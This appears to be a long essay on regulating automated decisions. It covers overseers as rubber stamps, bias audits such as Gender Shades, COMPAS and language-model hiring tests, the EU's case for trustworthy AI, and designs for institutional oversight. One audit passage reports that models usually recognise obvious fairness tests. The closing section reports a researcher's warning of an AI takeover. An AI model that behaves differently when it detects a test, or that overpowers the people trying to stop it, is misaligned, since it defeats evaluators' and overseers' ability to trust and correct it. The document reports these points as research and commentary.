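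A law that requires a human overseer so that somebody will be responsible can create the same injustice. The usual reply is that the overseer must also have authority, time and information. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control*, warns that a person without real influence is only "a human fig-leaf for automated decisions", and proposes seven criteria for telling meaningful involvement from rubber-stamping. TechDispatch's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor, tells organisations to give operators enough time, training and support and not to use them as a fallback when the system fails. In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* explains that the AI Act requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

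These conditions make it fair to hold an official responsible for how she handled a file, but she doesn't control the system. She may be able to release one application but not change the supplier of the background checks or the number of files she must read in a day. The people who can change those things must be held responsible for them.

### A rubber stamp on one refusal

Suppose nobody had looked into Taylor's result, and an official at the housing office had signed the letter refusing her. The official has a minute for each file, sees only the words "failed background check", and is not allowed to override the result. The letter gives the official's name and telephone number.

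Her signature corrects nothing because she has no information that would let her doubt the flag. How much that matters depends on how accurate the software is. If the flag had been right, signing would have wasted a minute of her time. A more accurate check would have spared Taylor the refusal without any help from her.

Taylor then rings the number and explains that the record is wrong. The official listens and says she can't change the result. A letter stating that software had made the decision would have been more honest, and Taylor might have looked for someone who could reverse it. Even if the flag had been right, the letter would have misled Taylor by offering a conversation that could not affect the outcome.

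When the mistake finally comes out, the official's signature is on the refusal. Her managers reprimand her for carelessness, although they set the one-minute target and forbade her to override the result. They keep their contract with the company that supplied the check and continue to screen applicants with the same software.

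## Why systems should be tested for bias, and what "free of bias" can mean

Catherine Taylor could say what was wrong with her refusal because it was based on a false record. But when a model marks an applicant down for her postcode, every fact in her file may be correct. She would have to see how the model treats other people before she could call the refusal discriminatory. Equality advocates therefore want organisations to test systems for bias before using them, instead of waiting for complaints.

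### How correct data can lead to discrimination

A model that predicts who will repay a loan or commit another crime learns from past records. If police watch one neighbourhood more closely than another, its residents will be arrested more often than people elsewhere who behave the same way, and a model trained on arrests will rate them as riskier. *Why Machine Learning May Lead to Unfairness* (Tolan, Miron and colleagues, 2019) acknowledges this problem in its own data, which counted a new arrest as reoffending. Records can also leave people out. The European Commission's White Paper gives the example of a system that works less well for women because its developers trained it mainly on data from men.

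Deleting the protected trait doesn't remove the bias, because other data can stand in for it. Suppose a bank removes ethnic origin from its files but keeps postcodes. Many past borrowers in one district defaulted, and 60% of one ethnic group live there, compared with 10% of another. If the model refuses an extra one in five applicants from that district, it turns away an extra 12% of the first group and 2% of the second, although it has no data on anyone's ethnicity.

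A refused applicant can't see this gap, but the bank has everyone's results and could quickly compare them. A duty to test gives the job to the organisation that can do it, and testing before launch lets it find the gap before it refuses anyone.

### Gender Shades

In 2017 Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ offered software that guessed from a photograph whether a person was male or female. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested the three products on official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose parliaments that had many women and together covered a wide range of skin colours. A dermatologist rated each person's skin type on a six-point medical scale.

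Microsoft's product had the lowest overall error rate, 6.3%, but it misclassified 20.8% of the darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men. IBM's misclassified 34.7% of the darker-skinned women. No product misclassified more than 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men. Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the portraits but well over half of each product's errors.

The usual test collections could easily have hidden this. In the two that Buolamwini and Gebru examined, about 80% and 86% of the people were lighter-skinned. Only 4.4% of the people in one collection were darker-skinned women, so a product could have failed on every one of those women and still scored above 95% overall.

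The pattern was much the same among the South African portraits alone, which were of consistent quality, so poorer photographs from some countries are unlikely to explain the result. The study tested products from 2017 on a task that does not decide who gets a loan or a job. It is still good evidence that an average can hide a serious failure, and the Commission cited it in the White Paper.

### The COMPAS dispute

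The COMPAS program scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. Broward County in Florida used it mainly when deciding whom to release before trial. In May 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica accused it of bias against Black defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compares the scores, which reporters obtained under the state's open-records law, with arrest records for the next two years. It counts any score above "low" as a prediction of reoffending.

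| Among 6,150 Black and white defendants | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Share of those who did not reoffend whom COMPAS rated medium or high risk | 45% (805 of 1,795) | 23% (349 of 1,488) |
| Share of those who reoffended whom COMPAS rated low risk | 28% (532 of 1,901) | 48% (461 of 966) |
| Share of those rated medium or high risk who reoffended | 63% (1,369 of 2,174) | 59% (505 of 854) |

ProPublica relied on the first two rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were about twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have received a score indicating higher risk. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, relied on the third row, which shows that Black and white defendants with such scores reoffended at roughly the same rate.

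Better data would not have settled the argument. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a processing error that had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, but correcting it barely changed the error rates in the first two rows. Defendants could not investigate for themselves. According to ProPublica, Northpointe gave reporters the basics of its formula, which included education and employment, but kept the calculations secret.

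### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both sides' tests could not have come out equal. For any tool that sorts people into high and low risk, and for any group of people,

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

where

- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend whom the tool wrongly rates as high-risk.
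- p, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value or precision, is the share of people rated high-risk who do reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate or miss rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool wrongly rates as low-risk.

The equation follows from counting people. The term p/(1 − p) is the number of reoffenders for each person who doesn't reoffend. Multiplying it by 1 − FNR gives the number of reoffenders the tool catches for each person who doesn't reoffend. The middle term is the number of false alarms for each reoffender caught, so the full product is the number of false alarms for each person who doesn't reoffend.

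Suppose a tool has a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, but half of the first group reoffend and only a fifth of the second do.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly rated high-risk | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly rated high-risk | 100 | 40 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

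The tool is equally precise in both groups and misses the same share of reoffenders, yet a person who would not reoffend is four times as likely to be rated high-risk in the first group as in the second. The court could insist on a false positive rate of 20% in both groups and keep the miss rate at 20%. The tool would then wrongly flag 160 people in the second group and correctly flag 160, so its precision there would fall to 50%. A judge would have to interpret the same rating differently depending on the defendant's group. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the tool wrongly flags no one.

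In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If COMPAS's precision and miss rate had matched its overall figures of 61% and 37% in both groups, the false positive rates would have been 42% and 26%, according to the equation. The actual rates were 45% and 23%. Most of the gap ProPublica found would therefore have appeared even with equal precision and miss rates. The rest came mainly from COMPAS missing a much larger share of white reoffenders.

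That doesn't show COMPAS is unbiased, because the equation takes the recorded base rate as given. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the 51% reflects policing. Chouldechova also showed that when a high-risk rating brings a harsher penalty, unequal false positive rates mean harsher treatment on average for people who don't reoffend in the group with the higher rate. She regards fairness as a social and ethical concept, which statistics alone can't settle. But a law that required a system to be "free of bias" on all of these measures at once would usually be impossible to satisfy.

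### The Catalan study

Professionals in Catalonia's juvenile justice system use a checklist called SAVRY to judge whether a young offender is likely to be violent again. They rate 24 risk factors, such as school achievement and violence at home, and then give an overall judgement. Tolan and colleagues asked whether machine learning could predict reoffending better. They had records of 4,753 people who had offended between the ages of 12 and 17, and compared the methods on the 855 whom professionals had assessed with SAVRY.

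The best model was somewhat more accurate than the checklist. Given one person who reoffended and one who didn't, it scored the reoffender higher 71% of the time, compared with 64% for the checklist's total score and 50% for guessing. But among people who didn't reoffend, the machine-learning models wrongly rated foreign nationals as high-risk almost twice as often as Spaniards. The checklist was generally fair on the study's measures, although it did worse for young people from the Maghreb, in north-west Africa. Models trained only on the professionals' ratings, with no data on nationality, still treated that group unequally.

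Chouldechova's equation helps explain the result. In this sample, 46% of foreign nationals and 32% of Spaniards reoffended, so the ratio of reoffenders to non-reoffenders, p/(1 − p), was 0.85 for foreign nationals and 0.47 for Spaniards. If the checklist had had the same precision and miss rate for both groups, its false positive rate would have been 1.8 times as high for foreign nationals as for Spaniards. Its error rates were closer to equal than that, which implies that its high-risk ratings were correct more often for foreign nationals than for Spaniards.

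The Commission also cited this study as evidence that algorithms for predicting reoffending can be biased, but the researchers had built the biased models themselves and no court had used them. The study shows how an agency could widen a gap by replacing a professional method with a more accurate one. Such a model may be hard to repair, because Miron and Tolan reported in a 2020 follow-up that the available corrections did not guarantee fair outcomes.

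### Audits of current language models

Most recent audits of language models copy an experiment that economists have long run on employers. Researchers write two identical job applications, put a typically white name on one and a typically Black name on the other, and count how often each succeeds.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave each of 14 models about 24,000 such pairs, for some 6,000 real American job postings, and asked whether to invite the candidate to a telephone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. Most of the later models also favoured women. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers first overcorrected for the old bias and then got better at removing it, because OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, from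 March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of comparisons. Being first on the list helped a candidate about as much as any demographic difference they measured, or more. Their test could not rule out a small demographic penalty when models ranked borrowers or patients.

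They also found that models usually recognise an obvious test. When the researchers asked a model to rank applications that were identical except for the names, and then asked it what the request had been for, it said the request was a fairness test 89% of the time. When they varied the quality of the applications to disguise the test, the figure fell to 2%. An audit that uses the obvious version may therefore show only how a model behaves when it recognises that it is being tested.

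Other test designs have produced larger gaps. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) added company names, descriptions of workplace culture and instructions to accept only the top 10% of candidates, and found differences of up to 12% in interview rates. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), assertive wording in a job advert lowered six models' scores for women. The effect came mainly from an explicit label stating the candidate's group, which many real applications lack. A bank or employer therefore learns most from a test that uses its own prompts, documents and selection rules.

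A model that passes a bias test may still discriminate later. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, compared 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications and found no difference in approvals by name. Yet the main model they studied carried information about race in its internal calculations, and amplifying that information reversed many of its decisions. A small amount of retraining could also make the model discriminate, so a lender that adapts a model after testing it would have good reason to test it again.

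A more basic limit of name-swapping is that it can't detect discrimination by postcode, because both applications in a pair contain the same one. A model that penalises a postcode where many members of a minority live treats the two applications identically and passes the test. To find that kind of discrimination, the lender has to compare results among real applicants, and then it has to choose between the measures of fairness that ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed over.

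### What a law can require in place of zero bias

A law can let an organisation choose which measure to use but require it to justify the choice. The justification would depend on the consequences of a mistake. If a high-risk rating keeps a defendant in jail, false alarms do grave harm, and a court has a strong reason to compare false positive rates. If the same rating gets someone a place in a treatment programme, a person the tool misses loses more than one it wrongly flags, so the miss rate matters more.

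Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, complain that the Act warns against unfair bias without specifying any measure of fairness. They expect this uncertainty to create legal risk and deter investment. They are right that companies need guidance, but a single measure would suit some uses badly. However, a company that is free to choose its measure can run several tests and report only the one it passed. Requiring it to choose and explain its measure before it sees the results would help prevent this.

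A law can also require organisations to search for a less discriminatory alternative, which is another way of deciding that serves their purpose equally well with less unequal effects. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that developers can almost always build several equally accurate models for the same task, and that these often differ in their effects on protected groups. A company that stops at the first accurate model may therefore be harming people for no benefit to itself. The paper proposes requiring a reasonable search by anyone who develops or uses predictive models in fields covered by civil rights law.

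Chouldechova's equation applies to every model, so searching for a better one cannot remove the conflict, but it can make the conflict less harmful. In the worked example, raising the precision from 0.8 to 0.9 in both groups would cut the false positive rates from 20% and 5% to about 9% and 2%. One group's rate would still be four times the other's, but the gap would shrink from 15 percentage points to about 7.

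In an American disparate impact case, a plaintiff can answer a company's justification by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) notes that several federal and state regulators had told companies to look for such alternatives during development. In 2026 the CFPB removed the effects test from the federal credit regulation, so that regulation now gives lenders less reason to look.

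### Why testing needs sensitive data

A bank can't compare approval rates by ethnic group unless it knows, or can estimate, who belongs to which group. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examined 79,251 personal loans that an American online platform made in 2019. Software approved and priced the loans without human involvement or data on race or gender. Coots and colleagues reasoned that if the prices matched each borrower's risk, the lender should earn about the same return from every group.

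The lender earned 9.1% a year on loans to women and 8.3% on loans to men, so women were paying too much for their level of risk. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%, against 8.3% to 8.8% for the other groups, which suggests that Black borrowers got relatively favourable terms. The lender withheld its risk scores, so Coots and colleagues trained a model on the same data, again without race or gender. Their model overestimated the risk of women and underestimated that of Black borrowers. Including race and gender would have corrected both errors, but they conclude that a lender who did this would break fair lending law.

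American law generally bars lenders from collecting these details, so the platform had estimated race from surnames and addresses, and gender from first names. Wrong guesses can make a gap between groups look smaller. Suppose a bank approves 70% of one group and 60% of another, the groups are the same size, and the bank mistakenly assigns a random fifth of each group to the other. It will measure approval rates of 68% and 62%, a gap of six points instead of ten.

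The privacy objection is that people have good reason not to want a bank or a public office to record their ethnicity, religion or health. Somebody could steal the data, or staff could use it for the discrimination the test was meant to find. The Dutch tax authority's records of dual nationality show this fear is realistic. Estimating these details instead of asking for them doesn't fully answer the objection, because the organisation then holds a guess about each person's ethnicity that the person didn't provide and may not be able to correct.

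An organisation can reduce the risk of sensitive data being misused by collecting it only from a sample of volunteers, keeping it away from the staff who make decisions, and deleting it after the test. The World Economic Forum's *What the EU is doing to foster human-centric AI* reports that the first draft of the AI Act similarly allowed providers to use sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. But volunteers may differ from everyone else, and may include too few people from a small minority for a reliable test. A regulator who forbids all use of sensitive data protects people from its misuse, but makes it much harder to find out whether a system discriminates against them.

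### Unbiased, or less biased than people

A company can object that its system should only have to be less biased than the people it replaces. If human recruiters discriminate more than the software does, banning the software for being imperfect leaves applicants with the more biased recruiters. Gao and colleagues compare their results with a field experiment in which 108 large American companies favoured applicants with white names by 1.6 percentage points. GPT-3.5-turbo did worse. Of the 13 later models, 11 had either a smaller gap, whichever group it favoured, or no gap that the researchers could distinguish from zero.

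The comparison is inexact because the employers received full applications for real vacancies, while the models read short profiles and answered yes or no. A gap in percentage points also means little without the overall success rate. In a 2004 American experiment, employers called back about 6.5% of applicants with Black names. The rate for applicants with white names was 3.2 points higher, which meant 50% more callbacks. If a model accepted 60% of applicants, the same gap would mean only about 5% more acceptances for the favoured group.

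The relative standard can also be stricter in practice. An agency that looked only at accuracy would have adopted the Catalan models, which were more accurate than the checklist, but the models would have failed a test that compared their false alarms with those of the professionals.

Averages also don't show who gains and who loses. Suppose recruiters favour men by three points and the software that replaces them favours women by two. The software is less biased overall, but a man it rejects because of his sex has still suffered discrimination. Gao and colleagues regard a preference in either direction as a failure of equal treatment.

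The relative standard is better suited to deciding whether to replace people than to excusing a gap that the organisation could remove. A bank that meets the standard should still have to look for a less discriminatory model. It also has to measure bias in its loan officers' decisions before it replaces them, using the same kinds of application and the same measure as for the model, because afterwards it may have only their old files.

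## Why regulators speak of trust

Oversight and bias tests protect the people an AI system makes decisions about. The European Commission also expects these measures to increase the use of AI, because it thinks many people hesitate to use it out of distrust and that good rules would change their minds.

Pieced together from several Commission documents, the argument has five steps:

1. People fear AI systems that they can't understand and that may treat them unfairly.
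2. Because of this fear, Europe uses less AI than it could.
3. Rules on oversight, non-discrimination and related matters make AI systems trustworthy.
4. People see that the rules exist, and trust the systems more.
5. Use grows, and brings economic and social benefits.

### From ethics guidelines to a draft law

The High-Level Expert Group on AI, 52 experts whom the Commission had appointed to advise it, developed the idea in its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The guidelines define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and set seven requirements for it. People must be able to oversee a system and keep their own power to decide. The system must be safe and reliable, protect privacy and handle data properly, be transparent, treat people fairly and without discrimination, and benefit society and the environment. Someone must also be accountable for what it does. Because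 oversight and non-discrimination are among the requirements, even an accurate system is not trustworthy if it discriminates or if nobody can correct it.

The guidelines were voluntary, and more than 350 organisations tried out the checklist that came with them. The European Commission concluded from their feedback that existing law already covered some of the requirements, but in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability or human oversight. Oversight therefore needed a new rule. Discrimination was already illegal, but the Commission worried that opaque systems would make breaches hard to prove, so the law against it mainly needed better enforcement.

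In its 2020 White Paper, the European Commission built on the guidelines to argue for legislation. It wrote that citizens fear being unable to defend their rights against algorithms they know so little about. It called lack of trust a main factor holding back AI, along with lack of investment and skills. The Commission proposed an "ecosystem of trust", with binding requirements for high-risk systems and a check before sale. It predicted that clear rules would build trust among consumers and businesses "and therefore speed up the uptake of the technology".

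The Commission cited no study showing that distrust was holding AI back, but it did put 2016 investment at about €3.2 billion in Europe, €6.5 billion in Asia and €12.1 billion in North America. If a hospital can't afford a diagnostic system, its patients' trust in the system won't change that. The Commission separately argued that companies want to know what the law allows before they invest. Rules could give them that certainty, and so increase the use of AI, even if public trust stayed the same.

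The Commission suggested a voluntary quality label to show which AI systems outside the high-risk class are trustworthy. The same reasoning applies to used cars. A buyer who can't tell a good car from a bad one will pay only an average price, so an owner gains little by keeping a car in good condition. A label lets careful companies profit from their care, provided that buyers believe it and careless companies can't get it.

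When the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, Margrethe Vestager, its executive vice-president for digital policy, said that with AI "trust is a must, not a nice to have" and promised that the rules would keep the EU competitive, according to the European Commission's *Europe fit for the Digital Age* (2021). She later defended the law in Open Forum's *Understanding Europe’s approach to AI*, where she called trust "an engine of innovation" and argued that AI will not reach its potential unless its users trust it. The final Act keeps this aim. Its first article refers to promoting the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy AI, as *Beyond Trustworthy AI* notes.

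### One safeguard with two jobs

The Commission argues that human oversight has to both reduce discrimination and reassure people. The White Paper attributed risks to fundamental rights partly to flaws in how companies design systems, including their human oversight, and partly to uncorrected bias in data. *Better together* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) gives the example of border police who review the airline passengers that software has flagged, partly to counterbalance the software's bias.

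Discrimination gives people a reason to distrust AI. A woman who hears that hiring software rates women lower may avoid employers who use it. She may feel more confident if she learns that a recruiter can overrule the software, and that confidence is justified if the recruiter corrects the software's bias. But she knows only that the recruiter can overrule it, so she may feel just as confident if the recruiter never does.

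Discrimination also does not always lead to distrust. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023) cites research in which people felt less outrage at discrimination by an algorithm than by a person. A biased system might therefore keep the public's trust. The paper also points out that groups with a history of suffering discrimination may reasonably distrust credentials that satisfy everyone else. Removing a model's bias may not be enough to gain their trust.

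### How far the AI Act makes oversight serve fairness

Step 3 assumes that oversight makes systems fairer. Corrêa and colleagues found three reasons in the literature to expect this. An overseer can correct biased results. A court can hold her or her employer responsible, whereas an AI system has no legal personality. She can also consider circumstances missing from the system's data. The paper calls this empathy. If an employee misses deadlines after a death in the family, software may count only the missed deadlines, while a manager can offer more time.

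These reasons for wanting oversight don't show that overseers succeed. Corrêa and colleagues concede that expecting people to counteract unfairness in AI may be asking a lot. They conclude that the AI Act only partly supports the three aims. The 144-page Act mentions fairness only five times and never defines it in its binding articles.

The official purpose of oversight has also shifted since 2019. The expert group's first requirement began with human autonomy, in a passage that PANELFIT's *Human agency and oversight* quotes. Article 14 of the Act instead requires overseers to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Protection from discrimination is a fundamental right, so Corrêa and colleagues read the article as a measure against bias, though it doesn't mention bias in those terms.

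Suppose a software company sells a hiring tool to a hospital. Before the tool goes on sale, the company has to work out how people can oversee it, but the hospital knows far more about the jobs and the applicants. The Act does not require the two to cooperate before the hospital starts using the tool, although the company must monitor its performance afterwards. Most of the Act's oversight measures are technical, such as the design of the screen, and few cover how the hospital should organise the work. This could leave too much of the burden on the recruiter.

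The Act also treats explanations as helpful to the recruiter. Corrêa and colleagues cite research in which people took an explanation as a general sign that a system was competent, without engaging with the explanation's content. An explanation can also increase trust in a system that is malfunctioning. The Act does not guarantee the recruiter enough time to examine explanations more carefully.

These gaps can make one another worse. The company may have designed the screen to show the tool's score before the recruiter reads the application. The hospital might prefer her to form her own view first, but it can't rearrange the screen. Corrêa and colleagues want companies and their customers to plan oversight together before first use, with interfaces that the customer can adjust. Under their proposal, the hospital would test the recruiter's tasks, set how long she has for them and train her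 in how people react to automation.

A small company with 500 customers can't plan a screen with each of them, so the adjustable interface is probably the more practical idea.

### More trust or better-placed trust

The British philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that people should trust what deserves it and distrust what doesn't, which philosophers call well-placed trust. She thinks more trust is the wrong aim. A government could raise trust in AI, for example, without improving the systems.

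Suppose two online services advise people about benefits, and 1,000 people consult each. One is right 95% of the time and the other 70%. If half of each service's users follow its advice, 175 people act on wrong advice, 25 from the better service and 150 from the worse one. If a campaign persuades 70% of each service's users to follow its advice, the total rises to 245. If people instead learn which service is better, so that 80% follow the better one and 20% the worse one, the total falls to 100. The same number of people trust the advice as at the start, but they have better reasons to.

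The Commission could fairly reply that distrust does harm too. At the start, 500 people ignored the better service, though it had given 475 of them the right answer. The Commission could also say that its rules are meant to improve systems first and win trust afterwards. This second reply is a good defence of requirements for accuracy or data quality, but it works less well for safeguards that people can see but can't check, such as a promise that a human will review the decision.

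Laux and colleagues agree with the Commission that nobody can command trust, and that the most promising way to encourage it is to show people signs of trustworthiness. But they warn that companies can exploit those signs, for example by appointing an ineffective overseer.

Honest disclosure can also fail to build trust. Laux and colleagues cite O'Neill's example of Britain, where the government had to give Parliament detailed annual reports on laboratory animal use. The reports seem only to have increased mistrust of scientists and drug companies. O'Neill also argues that most people can't assess the technical evidence themselves and have to rely on institutions that hold developers to account. Long test reports do little for an applicant who needs to know whether anyone independent has checked the results.

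### Trustworthiness as acceptable risk

Laux and colleagues' strongest objection to the Commission's 2021 proposal is that it equated trustworthiness with acceptable risk. The proposal banned practices whose risks the Commission considered unacceptable, and required that any risk remaining in a high-risk system be acceptable. A system that passed its conformity assessment could then go on sale as trustworthy.

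Under the proposal, the provider, who wants to sell the system, would usually decide what is acceptable. Suppose a credit model wrongly refuses 1% of good applicants overall but 4% of those from a small minority. The provider may find the average acceptable, though nobody has consulted the minority. The European Commission had said in the White Paper that independent assessment would increase trust, yet the proposal let many providers of high-risk systems assess their own.

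Hiring an outsider would not fully solve the problem. The proposal provided for "notified bodies", independent organisations that check whether products meet the rules. Providers could choose which body to hire and would pay it a fee. Laux and colleagues fear that these bodies would be lenient with providers to get more work from them.

The argument may also be circular. Researchers find that people who trust institutions tend to accept more technological risk, but don't know which causes the other. If trust in institutions leads people to accept risk, the AI Act will do little to reassure those who already distrust regulators. But people's experience of AI will matter more than its legal status if they trust a technology because they already accept its risks.

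Laux and colleagues also think it is futile to label a complex system trustworthy before it reaches the market. In their view, the organisations that build and use it have to keep earning trust through controls, communication and accountability.

Defenders of the Act can reply that a law needs a threshold, because an inspector can check whether an error rate is below a limit but has no test for whether a company deserves trust. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* gives a more favourable reading of the Act. High-risk systems carry the CE mark, which shows that a product conforms to EU rules. Human regulators back the certification, and users can rely on the mark instead of assessing the system themselves. Airline passengers rely on safety certificates in much the same way, without understanding engines.

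The duty to monitor systems after sale also partly addresses the complaint that the Act requires only one assessment. But a shortcut is only as reliable as the assessment behind it, so the objection to providers assessing their own risks remains. Solaiman (2025), in *The European Union’s Artificial Intelligence Act and trust*, adds that trust in healthcare depends on relationships among patients, professionals and regulators, which rules about risk leave out. A patient may accept an AI reading of her scan because she trusts the doctor who ordered it, regardless of the mark on the software.

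### Metzinger and ethics washing

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, helped write the 2019 guidelines and criticised them in the press as soon as they came out. In *Ethics washing made in Europe*, he said he was not proud of the compromise, though he still considered it the best text in the world on the subject.

He called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", according to extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. In his view, only people can be trustworthy, and an untrustworthy government with reliable AI would do wrong more effectively. Vestager later gave an example that supports him. She wrote that researchers in Poznań use facial recognition to help children with severe disabilities interact with others, while officials in Beijing use it to track residents. Testing how well the software recognises faces would not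 distinguish between these uses.

People do say they trust a bridge, however, and usually mean they trust the people who built and inspected it. *Keep Trusting* notes that philosophers have not agreed on what would make an AI system trustworthy. The AI Act also avoids part of Metzinger's objection by regulating particular uses of AI and banning some of them. But the provider's certificate still gives little information about the character of the organisation that will use the system.

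Metzinger also criticised industry's motives. At a conference in Paris, he told university leaders that corporations hoping to profit from AI had created an industry of "ethics washing", as Times Higher Education reported. He meant that they organised ethical debates to delay or avoid regulation. He described the talk of trustworthy AI as decoration for an investment strategy. He was drawing on his own experience in the group. It had asked him and Urs Bergmann, an algorithm developer for the online retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", or uses of AI that Europe should never allow, according to AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*. The article's full title blames industry for defusing the guidelines. Haggstrom (2019), who had worked with Metzinger on text left out of the final version, shared his disappointment.

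The debate did not prevent regulation. Two years later, the Commission proposed a binding law that included bans on practices such as social scoring. It is less clear whether the debate gave industry more time before the rules applied. The high-risk obligations will apply from December 2027, more than eight years after the guidelines, but much of that delay is due to the legislative process and the 2026 postponement.

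Metzinger was also unhappy with the White Paper. In *Und was ist mit der Ethik*, he and Coeckelbergh found its proposals unconvincing, and the article's introduction raises the question of whether the group's ethicists had been a fig leaf. Metzinger wanted stronger ethics behind the "trustworthy" label, but in a 2021 interview with the German magazine Forschung & Lehre, he called Europe's basic idea exactly right. He said Europe had already lost parts of the technology race to the United States and China, and that ethically trustworthy products might give it a selling point.

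### Laux's institutionalised distrust

Laux would design oversight on the assumption that overseers sometimes fail. He takes the idea from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who noticed that democracies create trust by building distrust into their institutions. Voters can trust a politician partly because elections and courts limit the damage if that trust is misplaced. Laux condenses Sztompka's twelve democratic principles into six for AI oversight, meant mainly for public bodies.

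Suppose a city agency uses a model to recommend whether to grant each application for a housing allowance. A caseworker makes the decision, an appeals panel hears complaints, and auditors check the records. Laux calls the caseworkers first-degree overseers because they can change the original decision. The panel and the auditors are second-degree overseers, who can only correct it afterwards.

Overseers of either kind may lack competence or have the wrong incentives. A caseworker may not know when the model tends to fail, or may agree with it because her manager counts closed files. An auditor may not know enough statistics to find a bias, or may keep quiet about one because he wants the agency to hire him again.

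The principle of justification requires the agency to show that its oversight works. Laux supports a proposal by Ben Green that public bodies justify their use of an algorithm in writing and back their oversight plans with experiments. The agency could take 1,000 old applications, establish the right answers and find that the model's recommendation is wrong in 100. Caseworkers who don't know which ones are wrong might correct 40 of them and overturn 18 of the 900 correct recommendations. The number of errors would fall from 100 to 78, which is a reason to keep the caseworkers, but they would still miss 60 of the 100 wrong recommendations. Such a test works for facts like income, but Laux warns that it can create an illusion of certainty about fairness, which people disagree about.

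Periodical mandates limit how long an overseer serves. The agency might give an audit firm a non-renewable four-year contract, so the firm gains nothing by pleasing the agency. But a new firm needs time to learn the system, and Laux accepts that rotation can reduce competence.

Collective decisions make it harder for one careless or corrupt person to do harm, and they can improve judgement. If three panel members are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them is right about 90% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right even less often, about 35% of the time. The gain shrinks if all three read the model's recommendation first, because they may make the same mistake. The AI Act requires two people to confirm a match by certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Laux thinks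 two people may guard against bad incentives, but that a group generally needs at least three members for combining judgements to make it more accurate.

Laux uses "limited competence of institutions" to mean limits on their powers. The city might let its auditors report faults but not decide applications or choose the software, and have another body with similar technical skills check the auditors. He suggests that competition between providers of oversight could help, but firms competing for the agency's contract have a reason to be lenient, as do the auditors he worries about who want repeat business. It would be safer for the city council to choose and pay the auditors.

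Justiciability and accountability mean that applicants can appeal or go to court when oversight fails. Laux also considers making overseers liable for intentional or negligent failures. The agency would have to limit a caseworker's liability to things she had the power and time to change. Otherwise she would take blame that belongs to the agency's managers, as Elish warned.

Under the principle of transparency, the agency would tell applicants whether caseworkers can overrule the model in practice and whether they use AI to help check its output. It would also publish its test results in language applicants can understand.

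Laux expects all the principles to improve incentives wherever they apply, but he is less sure of their effect on competence. He bases these predictions on democratic theory and did not test them on a working agency.

Once the city agency publishes its test, applicants will learn that caseworkers missed 60 of the 100 wrong recommendations, and some will trust the agency less. That would be a setback for the Commission, which wants trust to increase use. It could be an improvement by Laux's standard that trust should be well placed, because an applicant who knows the figure has good reason to check her refusal and appeal. She can't take her application to a competing agency, so her distrust won't reduce the use of AI as losing a customer might. It is more likely to lead to more appeals, and the agency will need enough people to hear them.

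## Why some fear losing control of capable systems

Some researchers want AI controlled before release mainly because it may act against its operators' intentions, and people might never be able to undo the result. An applicant who appeals against a wrong refusal assumes that an official can reverse it and that the software won't work against that official. These researchers expect neither assumption to hold for very capable AI systems.

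Paul Christiano said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that he sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to the transcript in 80,000 Hours' *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them would have no more chance than a private citizen fighting the US military. Christiano co-invented the training of AI on human feedback, which made today's chatbots possible, and he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

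### From high scores to takeover

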